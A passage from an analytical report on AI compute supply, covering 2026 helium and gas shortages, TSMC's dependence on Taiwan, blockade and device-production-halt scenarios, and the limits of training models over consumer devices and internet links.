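The same war disrupted the supply of helium, which chip factories use to draw heat away from wafers during production. Qatar produces about 30% of the world's helium, mostly as a byproduct of natural gas. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged a Qatari gas facility, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped ships from carrying the gas out. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) explains that helium has no affordable substitute. A physicist interviewed there said that neon might work but could cost 10,000 times as much.

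Taiwan looked especially exposed. In 2025 it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea, the largest producer of memory chips, reportedly had enough helium to last until June. Transformer also warned about bromine, another chipmaking material from the region, and about higher energy prices and a possible fall in investment by Gulf funds.

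Electricity was the most urgent worry. Zuhair, in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a ‘Black Swan’ For Chips*, cited a report by the bank Barclays that Taiwan had only 11 days of liquefied natural gas in storage. Taiwan relies on gas for much of its electricity, and TSMC uses more than a tenth of the island's power. But the lights would go out after 11 days only if every delivery stopped. If storage holds S days of normal use and a share x of deliveries stops, it lasts

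S / x

days. If a third of deliveries had come from Qatar, 11 days of stock would have lasted 33 days, which is enough time to order gas elsewhere.

By mid-April, Taiwan's government had secured enough gas to last until at least the end of May. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) also shows that the company had several helium suppliers in different regions and its own reserve. TSMC expected no disruption in the near term, though it thought some chemicals and gases would cost more. SK Hynix told Reuters there was "almost no chance" of any effect on its production.

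The shortage lasted longer than many people had expected in spring, and export restrictions by other governments made it worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own supply (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026), and China imposed a temporary ban on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026). By then the United States had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In October the US government, which had sold its own helium reserve two years earlier, added helium to its list of critical materials, giving producers more access to federal finance. The world was still short of helium that month, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026).

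TSMC's results through the year show no sign of a disruption.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.9 | 66.2% |
| Second | 40.2 | 67.7% |
| Third | 46.7 | 66.4% |
| Fourth, company forecast | 52.3 to 54.3 | 65% to 67% |

TSMC shipped more wafers in the third quarter, according to 张, so higher prices alone don't explain its rise in revenue. The company attributed the small drop in gross margin that quarter mainly to the launch of 2-nanometer production, not to the price of gases. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November hadn't heard of any chip plants closing, but Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had limited its deliveries.

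Chip output could keep rising despite the loss of 30% of the world's helium because chipmakers could outbid other users for what remained. Suppose, for illustration, that the world produced 100 units before the war and chip factories used 25 of them. With 70 units left, the factories could still buy all 25, leaving other customers with 45 instead of 75. Helium is a very small part of a chip's cost, so chipmakers can afford to pay several times the usual price, while a company that fills party balloons can't. The war confirms that a shortage of a material need not stop production, even when factories can't replace it with anything else.

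The evidence is less clear for memory. The DRAM shortage began before the war, but a lack of helium could have made it slightly worse without anyone noticing.

The war is good evidence against the idea that any break in the supply chain stops advanced chipmaking. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a war over Taiwan, because nobody attacked a leading-edge chip factory and Taiwan's ports stayed open. There was also a large alternative supplier of helium, whereas there is no alternative to TSMC of comparable size.

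### Taiwan's share and the new plants abroad

TSMC doesn't publish the share of its advanced chips that come from Taiwan, but it can be estimated from the opening dates of the company's foreign plants. TSMC makes 2-nanometer chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Its first foreign plant to make 3-nanometer chips, in Arizona, doesn't start production until 2027. So in late 2026 both generations came entirely from Taiwan. They accounted for 41% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, and they include the chips for Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator.

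The first Arizona plant makes some of the 5-nanometer generation of chips, which brought in another 28%. If it made a tenth of them, Taiwan would still account for about 96% of TSMC's revenue from 5-nanometer and newer chips. Samsung and Intel make some advanced chips elsewhere, so Taiwan's share of the world total is lower, perhaps below Akimitsu's older figure of 92%. TSMC makes most AI accelerators, and Taiwan's share of those is probably still around 90%.

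Packaging is similarly concentrated, because most of the plants that account for TSMC's 90% share are in Taiwan. When TSMC made the first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator in Arizona in 2025, it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Intel is developing an alternative called EMIB-T. In July 2026, Wei welcomed the competition as a way to ease the packaging shortage, according to LSEG.

In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, adding packaging plants and at least four factories in all. Wei declined to give a schedule, saying it would depend on demand. The second Arizona plant is now due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. Wei said in October that the company was also considering sites in Texas.

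TSMC plans to build a "Gigafab cluster" in Arizona, its term for a group of plants that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. At an assumed $18,000 a wafer, TSMC's accelerator revenue of about $22 billion in 2025 corresponds to about 100,000 wafers a month, or fewer if part of the money was for packaging. A finished cluster could therefore make roughly as many accelerator wafers as TSMC sold in 2025, if phone makers and other customers gave up their share. But AI companies will probably want several times as many by the time the cluster is finished.

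Taiwan's share will fall slowly, because TSMC plans to build 13 leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. It also starts production of each new process in Taiwan, so that the factory can work closely with the research teams. Plants abroad are therefore likely to remain behind in technology even as they grow. AI developers could do a great deal with chips one generation old, so this lag matters less for a recovery than it might seem.

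Duplicating factories also costs money. Taiwan News reported that the profit of TSMC's American subsidiary fell to $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, from more than $100 million the quarter before. TSMC expects foreign plants to reduce its gross margin by about 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 or 4 points over the next few years. On the third quarter's revenue, 4 points is about $1.9 billion, or 7% of operating profit. That is a modest price for some protection against losing Taiwan, and TSMC can afford it mainly because of AI.

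### What a blockade would do to AI

In a blockade, Taiwan could lose all its gas deliveries at once. If it still had 11 days of gas in storage, the government could keep the power on for longer than that by burning more coal and cutting off some users, and it might protect TSMC's supply. But the chip factories would still run short of imported chemicals and parts. TSMC had 82 days of inventory at the end of September, including unfinished wafers, but most of it would be stuck on the island.

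The effect on AI depends on how many accelerators companies could still make elsewhere. Normally a fleet of 100 would grow to 250 in a year, by adding 150. If factories outside Taiwan could supply a share f of those additions, the fleet would reach

100 + 150f

The table shows how far a one-year blockade would set back AI compute, assuming the usual growth resumed as soon as the blockade ended and no chips wore out.

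| Share of new compute still available | Fleet after a year | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 12 months |
| 10% | 115 | 10 months |
| 30% | 145 | 7 months |
| 50% | 175 | 5 months |

In late 2026 the first two rows are probably the most realistic. The last row could become possible in the 2030s if the Arizona cluster grows as planned and has its own packaging. The setback would be longer in practice, because restarting idle factories takes time and some unfinished wafers would be ruined. But it could be shorter if AI companies used the year to save money and build data centers, and then bought chips faster than before.

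A setback of about a year would be costly for AI companies but would not end advanced AI. Existing chips would keep running, and developers would have more reason to look for efficient algorithms. The damage to the wider economy might matter more. If customers stopped paying for AI and investors stopped lending, growth would not resume when shipping did.

Destroying the factories would be much worse than closing them. If other countries started with 10% of the old output and doubled it every two years, they would need almost seven years to return to the prewar level. If they doubled it only every four and a half years, they would need 15 years, which is Schneider's figure.

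## From 2027: what a halt in device production would do to AI

In this scenario, nobody can assemble phones, tablets or personal computers from January 2027, but chip factories keep running. The halt might last one year or five. While a halt in chipmaking would stop AI's computing power from growing, a halt in device production could speed up that growth for a while, because phone and computer makers would no longer need their share of the world's memory and wafers.

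This assumes server assembly also continues, which isn't guaranteed. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, has earned more from servers and networking equipment than from consumer electronics since 2025. Quanta, another Taiwanese company, makes both laptops and AI servers. Whatever closed their phone and laptop plants might also close their server plants. If it did, AI companies would be short of assembled servers within weeks.

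The five-year case is unlikely, because assembly is much easier to move than chipmaking. Apple's suppliers assembled about a quarter of its iPhones in India in 2025, up from a few percent in 2022. With customers waiting and chips piling up, companies would probably have new assembly plants running within a year or two. The five-year case is still useful as an extreme, because it gives the slower effects time to appear.

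### The Zhengzhou stoppage of 2022

The nearest precedent is a small shortfall in Apple's phone production in late 2022. In October and November, Covid restrictions and then protests disrupted Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou, China, where about 200,000 people assembled most of Apple's high-end phones. Analysts expected Apple to end the year about 6 million phones short, or 0.5% of the phones sold worldwide that year. Production was close to normal again by early January 2023.

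Apple's iPhone revenue in that quarter was 8% lower than a year earlier, partly because of a strong dollar. Its revenue from services such as apps and storage rose 6%, because that revenue came from phones people already had. TSMC's revenue fell slightly, from $20.2 billion to $19.9 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the disruption, and there is no sign that the phone shortage slowed its spread.

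A one-year halt in 2027 would remove about 160 times as many phones as the Zhengzhou disruption did. Zhengzhou is therefore weak evidence about the effect on chip factories, whose operators could treat a few lost weeks as a delay. It is better evidence about revenue from existing devices, and that revenue kept growing while new devices were scarce.

### Which factories could switch to AI

Some of the capacity that supplies devices could be used for AI almost immediately, but some never could. The times in the table are rough estimates, except the 16-week figure, which comes from Epoch AI's study of the AI chip supply chain.

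| Capacity | Possible use in AI | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | Accelerators and server processors | About 16 weeks from wafer to finished accelerator if a design for that process exists; a year or more if not |
| Low-power DRAM | Memory for server processors | Weeks to a few months |
| DRAM lines converted to HBM | Memory for accelerators | Six months to a year |
| Flash storage | Data-center storage | A few months |
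| Power-management chips | Power supply in servers | Several months, for some designs |
| Camera sensors | Very little | – |
| Displays | None | – |

Leading-edge wafers are the easiest to redirect, because the same machines can make phone processors or AI accelerators. TSMC can also move some production between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer generations, according to LSEG.

Converting a memory line is harder because HBM requires extra steps, which Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* describes. The manufacturer has to make tiny vertical connections through each chip and then bond the chips into a stack, and a phone-memory line lacks some of the equipment for this. Even on a finished line, HBM takes about half a year to go from blank wafer to tested stack.

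But memory makers wouldn't have to convert everything, because AI servers already use the same low-power memory as phones. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside two Rubin accelerators, has up to 1.5 terabytes of it. The memory for 950 million phones with 8 gigabytes each would be enough for about 5 million Vera processors, with no change to the factory. Memory makers could then convert lines that had been making other server memory.

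Display factories make large sheets of glass with simple, widely spaced transistors, so their machines can't produce processors or memory. Chipmakers can still use the buildings. In 2024 TSMC bought a plant in Tainan from the display maker Innolux to use for advanced packaging. TSMC had to install new equipment, but it saved the time of constructing a building.

A memory maker would have to guess how long the halt would last. If it spent nine months converting a line and phone assembly resumed after twelve, it would miss an enormous backlog of phone orders. In the one-year case, most memory makers would probably sell what they could to data centers, store some of the rest, and convert lines only for AI customers willing to sign long contracts. Some customers would be willing to sign. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that large buyers have reportedly offered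 to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

### How many accelerators a year of phone memory could supply

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what AI could gain. If 1.1 billion phones have 8 gigabytes of memory each, they contain 8.8 billion gigabytes. An accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM would need

8.8 billion / 288 ≈ 30 million

so a year's phones contain as much memory as about 30 million accelerators. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so the same factories could supply memory for only about 10 million.

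The inputs vary in quality:

- The number of phones is about right for 2026. IDC (2026) forecast 1.09 billion in May, and even its lowest forecast, in IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights*, was just over 1 billion. For 2027, IDC's forecast implies only about 950 million.
- The 8 gigabytes per phone is an assumption. Cheap phones often have 4 and expensive ones 12 or more. The average may be falling, because makers are saving memory, or rising, because the cheapest phones are disappearing.
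- The 288 gigabytes is the specification of Nvidia's B300 accelerator, which Epoch AI confirms. Rubin has the same amount.
- The wafer ratio of three is Micron's figure for an older type of HBM, and the ratio for the newest type is probably higher.

With 950 million phones, the estimate falls to about 8.8 million accelerators. If those phones have 6 gigabytes each and the wafer ratio is four, it falls further, to about 5 million. IDC expects 227 million computers to ship in 2027. If they have 16 gigabytes each, their memory could supply another 4 million accelerators at the original wafer ratio.

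For comparison, the world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips in July 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate that the newsletter *Weekly* quotes from the New York Times. Epoch AI values the HBM made for 2025's accelerators at about $31.6 billion, which is 2.4 billion gigabytes at an assumed $13 a gigabyte. After conversion, the phone factories could add roughly the same amount, about 2.5 billion gigabytes of HBM a year.

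### Packaging and power would limit the gain

More memory would help only until another input ran short. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and that memory then took its place. A sudden supply of memory could make the bottleneck packaging again, which TSMC's customers were already short of in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC packaged 580,000 to 625,000 wafers' worth of chips for 2025's accelerators. Assuming each packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators the size of a B300, 8.8 million extra accelerators would need about 590,000 wafers. That is about as much packaging as the whole world had for 2025's accelerators, and AI companies would need it on top of what they already planned to use.

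Processors would be much less of a problem. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers were available for 2025's 3- to 5-nanometer chips, and that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of them. If one wafer gives 20 working accelerators, 8.8 million accelerators would take 440,000 wafers. Phones probably used over a million, so AI could use only about a third of the wafers freed by halting phone production. Some of the rest could become server processors, most of which don't need this kind of packaging.

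Electricity is the other limit. A B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 8.8 million of them would draw up to 12.3 gigawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment also need power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data center draws about twice its accelerators' rated power, and Epoch AI's study of AI power demand uses a factor of 2.5. The total would then be 25 to 31 gigawatts. New York State's peak demand is about 31 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all the world's AI compute in mid-2026 at a similar level.

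The extra accelerators would need as much power as at least 25 one-gigawatt data centers, which nobody could connect in a year. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, thought some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would be harder. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

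AI companies would therefore gain little from a one-year halt. If they had planned to install 12 million accelerators in 2027 and managed to package and power 10% more, they would gain 1.2 million, about a seventh of the number the phone memory could supply.

Cheaper memory wouldn't make much difference either. The four largest US designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and by the end of that year HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost. Nvidia alone had $194 billion of data-center revenue in the year to January 2026. Even if Nvidia had bought all those components, memory would have been less than 18% of what its customers paid. Halving the price of HBM would cut the price of an accelerator by less than 9%, and only if Nvidia passed on the saving.

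### Five years without phone orders

Over five years, packaging and power would be less of an obstacle. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. Developers have taken some of the largest data centers from empty land to operation in under two years. By 2029, AI companies could probably use most of the memory that would otherwise have gone into phones.

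The memory from the phone factories would matter less by then, because the amount is fixed while HBM output keeps growing. If HBM output doubles every year from 2.4 billion gigabytes in 2025, it would reach 9.6 billion in 2027, and an extra 2.5 billion would equal about four months of growth. If output grows by only 50% a year, the extra memory would equal about 11 months of growth. Doubling may be too optimistic without a halt, since much of that growth would have to come from memory that phones now use. In either case, AI would gain those months only once.

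The costs would build up more slowly. At the rate of late 2026, TSMC would lose about $39 billion a year in revenue from phone makers, and perhaps a similar amount from makers of computers, tablets and consoles. In the third quarter of 2026, it could have covered its capital spending without the phone revenue, but probably not without the other device revenue as well, unless other customers took the wafers. They probably would take many of them, since demand for TSMC's newest chips far exceeded supply.

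Memory makers would be in a more difficult position. They could lose most of their phone and computer sales in a few weeks, while converting a production line takes months. Prices would fall steeply, as in 2023, and some companies might cut investment just as AI needed new lines. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend more than $500 billion on new plants in South Korea. They would probably delay some of these plans unless AI customers had committed to buying the output.

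New chip generations would also arrive without phone makers as early customers. TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, the successor to its 2-nanometer process, in 2028, and both phone and AI companies have shown strong interest in it, according to LSEG. Without phone orders, AI and server designs would have to cover more of the early costs, and a one-year delay would be plausible. That delay alone could cancel out the growth AI had gained from phone memory.

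A five-year halt could therefore leave AI with either more compute or less. AI would probably gain in the second and third years, when conversions were finished and the current generation of chips was still competitive. By the fifth year, slower progress in manufacturing could outweigh the extra memory. Even then, the AI industry would be unlikely to go without new chips, because AI customers would still be paying for them.

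### How many people would lose their connection

Device lifetimes determine how quickly people would go offline. In a stable market, the average lifetime is the number of devices in use divided by the number sold each year. With roughly 5.5 billion smartphones in use and 1.2 billion sold in a normal year, a phone lasts about 4.6 years, so owners retire about 22% of phones annually. Shipments are measured fairly well, but the number in use is a rough estimate.

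That figure overstates how many people would lose access, because most owners retire a phone that still works. In a halt they would keep it, replace the battery or sell it. Many people also have a computer, a tablet or a spare phone. The share of internet users who would lose their last working device each year is unknown, so the table uses three assumed rates, each held constant and starting from the 6.3 billion people online in 2026. As in the earlier data-supply calculation, it treats the stock of text as equal to 12 years of current output.

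| Users losing their last device each year | Offline after one year | Stock of text after one year | Offline after five years | Stock of text after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 billion | −0.2% | 1.4 billion | −3.5% |
| 10% | 0.6 billion | −0.4% | 2.6 billion | −6.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 billion | −0.8% | 4.2 billion | −12% |

The changes in the stock of text are relative to a world with no halt. Even in the worst row, where two-thirds of today's users have gone offline, developers would have only 12% less text, because most of it already exists. The table leaves out the roughly 200 million people who would otherwise have come online each year, but including them would change the results only slightly.

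The rate would probably be low at first and rise later, as people used up spare phones and batteries wore out. If factories kept making parts such as batteries and screens, repair shops could keep most phones working for years. If the halt stopped parts as well, the 20% row would become more realistic by the third or fourth year.

The halt would have a greater effect on data that has to be recent. Chat logs, reactions to answers and information about new events come from people who are online now, so losing 41% of users could mean losing a similar share of this material. But the loss would be smaller for most developers, because heavy AI users tend to have better devices and more money for repairs. People with one cheap phone would go offline first, so models would get worse at keeping up with how those people speak and what they need, while continuing to improve at mathematics and code.

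### How much AI spending comes from advertising and subscriptions

Revenue from consumers pays for a large part of the AI build-out. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two of them, Google and Meta, depend mainly on advertising. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, including about $295 billion from advertising, $59 billion from cloud services, and $48 billion from consumer subscriptions, app sales and devices. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion, 98% of it from advertising.

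Most of these ads reach people through phones and computers, but the devices can be old. The revenue Alphabet and Meta would lose in a halt depends on which users went offline. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta earned about $68 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, compared with about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific and an average of $13 worldwide. If 10% of users went offline in a year, and each had brought in about as much revenue as the average Asian user, Meta would lose only about 4% of its revenue.

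If both companies lost 4% of their advertising revenue, they would lose about $20 billion a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for the year and Meta up to $145 billion, so the loss would equal about 6% of the combined $350 billion. After five years at the same rate, 41% of users would be offline. If each of those users had brought in half the average advertising revenue, the companies would be losing about $100 billion a year, more than a quarter of their planned 2026 capital spending.

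Neither company has much spare cash to absorb such a loss. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The two companies would therefore have to borrow to replace lost advertising revenue, or build less. In August, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but AI share prices fell that autumn, which made investors more cautious.

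The indirect effects could be larger than the loss of users. Phone makers, mobile operators and app developers would have less reason to advertise when nobody could buy a phone. More than half a trillion dollars of yearly phone sales would disappear, along with the jobs of people who make and sell phones. A recession would reduce advertising in general. These effects don't depend on many people going offline, so the economic damage might reach AI within a year, long before any shortage of data.

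Subscriptions are a smaller but probably steadier source of money. People can use a paid chatbot on a five-year-old phone because the computing happens in a data center. A company such as OpenAI, which earned most of its 2025 revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, would lose some subscribers when their devices failed or they lost their jobs. It would also have trouble adding new ones in countries where many people did not yet have a smartphone.

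Business customers need computers too, but they would be among the last to go without. They can buy used machines at prices that many households couldn't afford, and they can keep an office laptop for eight years instead of four. AI agents run on remote servers, so a programmer with an old computer could direct ten of them as easily as one. Growing companies would have more difficulty because they would need machines for new employees, and some might use more AI instead of hiring.

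Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent much of their AI compute to other businesses, which gives them some protection from a fall in consumer revenue. Companies could also reassign accelerators that consumers stopped using. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Some of the rest selects the posts and ads that people see on their phones. If fewer people were online, Meta and Google could use those accelerators to train models or rent them out. Demand for AI compute was well above supply in 2026, so consumer revenue could fall without leaving many accelerators idle, as long as businesses still had money to spend.

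### Could existing devices replace data centers?

Existing phones and computers also contain a large amount of computing power. If AI companies could use it, it might make up for some of what data centers couldn't get. We can compare the two using Epoch AI's unit for AI hardware, the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's figure as 1,979 trillion.

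| Hardware | Number in use | Operations per second, each | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5.5 billion (assumed) | 5 trillion (assumed) | 14 million |
| Gaming graphics cards | 200 million (assumed) | 100 trillion (assumed) | 10 million |
| AI accelerators, end of 2025 | – | – | 15.7 million |
| AI accelerators, end of 2026 | – | – | About 39 million |

The 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the 2026 figure assumes 2.5-fold growth. In theory, consumer devices had more computing power than the AI fleet at the end of 2025, but a bit over half as much a year later. The device figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because nobody counts the processors in use by speed.

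Very little of this computing power is usable for advanced AI. A phone running at full speed gets hot within minutes and drains its battery, so it could work only slowly and while charging. It also has too little memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a phone with 4 gigabytes free could hold about 250 million parameters, and a single copy of a trillion-parameter model would need 4,000 phones. If data had to pass through the phones in order, with a delay of 40 milliseconds at each step, one pass through the model would take 160 seconds, not counting the time for calculations. In a data center, the same pass takes a small fraction of a second.

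Running a finished model is easier than training one and takes about one byte of memory per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would still need 250 phones, and each token would take at least 10 seconds. A 4-billion-parameter model fits on one phone and doesn't need the internet. Existing devices could therefore run simple assistants and translation without data centers, but not the models that do research or long programming tasks.

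### Training over ordinary internet links

Researchers have made real progress with larger machines connected by the internet. The main difficulty is that computers training the same model have to keep their copies in agreement. If they exchange every parameter after each step, the time for one exchange is about

2 × parameters × bits per parameter / upload speed

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI uses this speed to estimate how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, over such connections. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

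Training systems avoid this by communicating less often and sending less each time. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of machines trains alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes. Developers can also round the numbers to fewer bits and send only the largest changes, saving the others for later. Training this way is less efficient. Using eight groups instead of one is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a data center for the same result.

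The table compares the largest such runs of 2025 and 2026 with the largest known run of any kind. The compute figures for the internet runs use the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Machines of approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200 accelerators |
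| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Largest known run, mid-2026 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | Data center |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the internet runs. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did over the course of the run. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, compressed by the software to less than 1/146 of their original size. The accelerators were therefore busy about 94% of the time, on connections limited to 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in a data center in 2023.

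Covenant-72B was trained on data-center accelerators, not consumer devices. Each participant needed eight B200s, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The project shows that the accelerators don't all have to be in one place.

The training of Pluralis-8B was closer to what owners of ordinary computers could do. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the model into seven consecutive parts, so each machine had to hold only one. At 16 bytes per parameter, one part needs about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card but not on most cards or any phone. Each batch of text passed through seven machines, one for each part, and the corrections then passed back through them. Over the 40 days, there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures of machines, and the software routed work around those that had left.

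Sending the results from one part to the next would normally have taken over three seconds per batch on a 200-megabit connection. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these results took up only about a hundredth of the space. To keep their copies in agreement, machines holding the same part averaged a small random sample of their parameters every few steps while training continued. The run was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s in a data center with the same theoretical computing power.

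The project required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits a second, because exchanges failed more often in tests at 100 and 50. A typical home upload speed is less than a third of that, so most of the world's gaming computers couldn't have joined, even though the software was designed for them. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, also ran some of the machines itself.

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run, and Pluralis-8B about a twenty-thousandth. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, but doubted that it would catch up this decade. Growth has since been much slower, with Covenant-72B using only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience.

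In 2020, people lent their computers to Folding@home, a protein simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, the network performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 40 times as much as Covenant-72B used but only 4% of the largest known run. This estimate assumes that training would be as easy to divide up as protein simulation.

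Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because each can make its own attempts at a task and send back only the results. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines making the attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the model. Each machine making attempts still had to run the whole model, which rules out phones and most home computers.

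This pool of devices would also shrink during a halt. If 10% of consumer devices failed each year while the AI fleet kept growing 2.5-fold annually, the devices' theoretical computing power would fall from about 60% of the fleet's at the end of 2026 to about 22% a year later and 8% the year after that.
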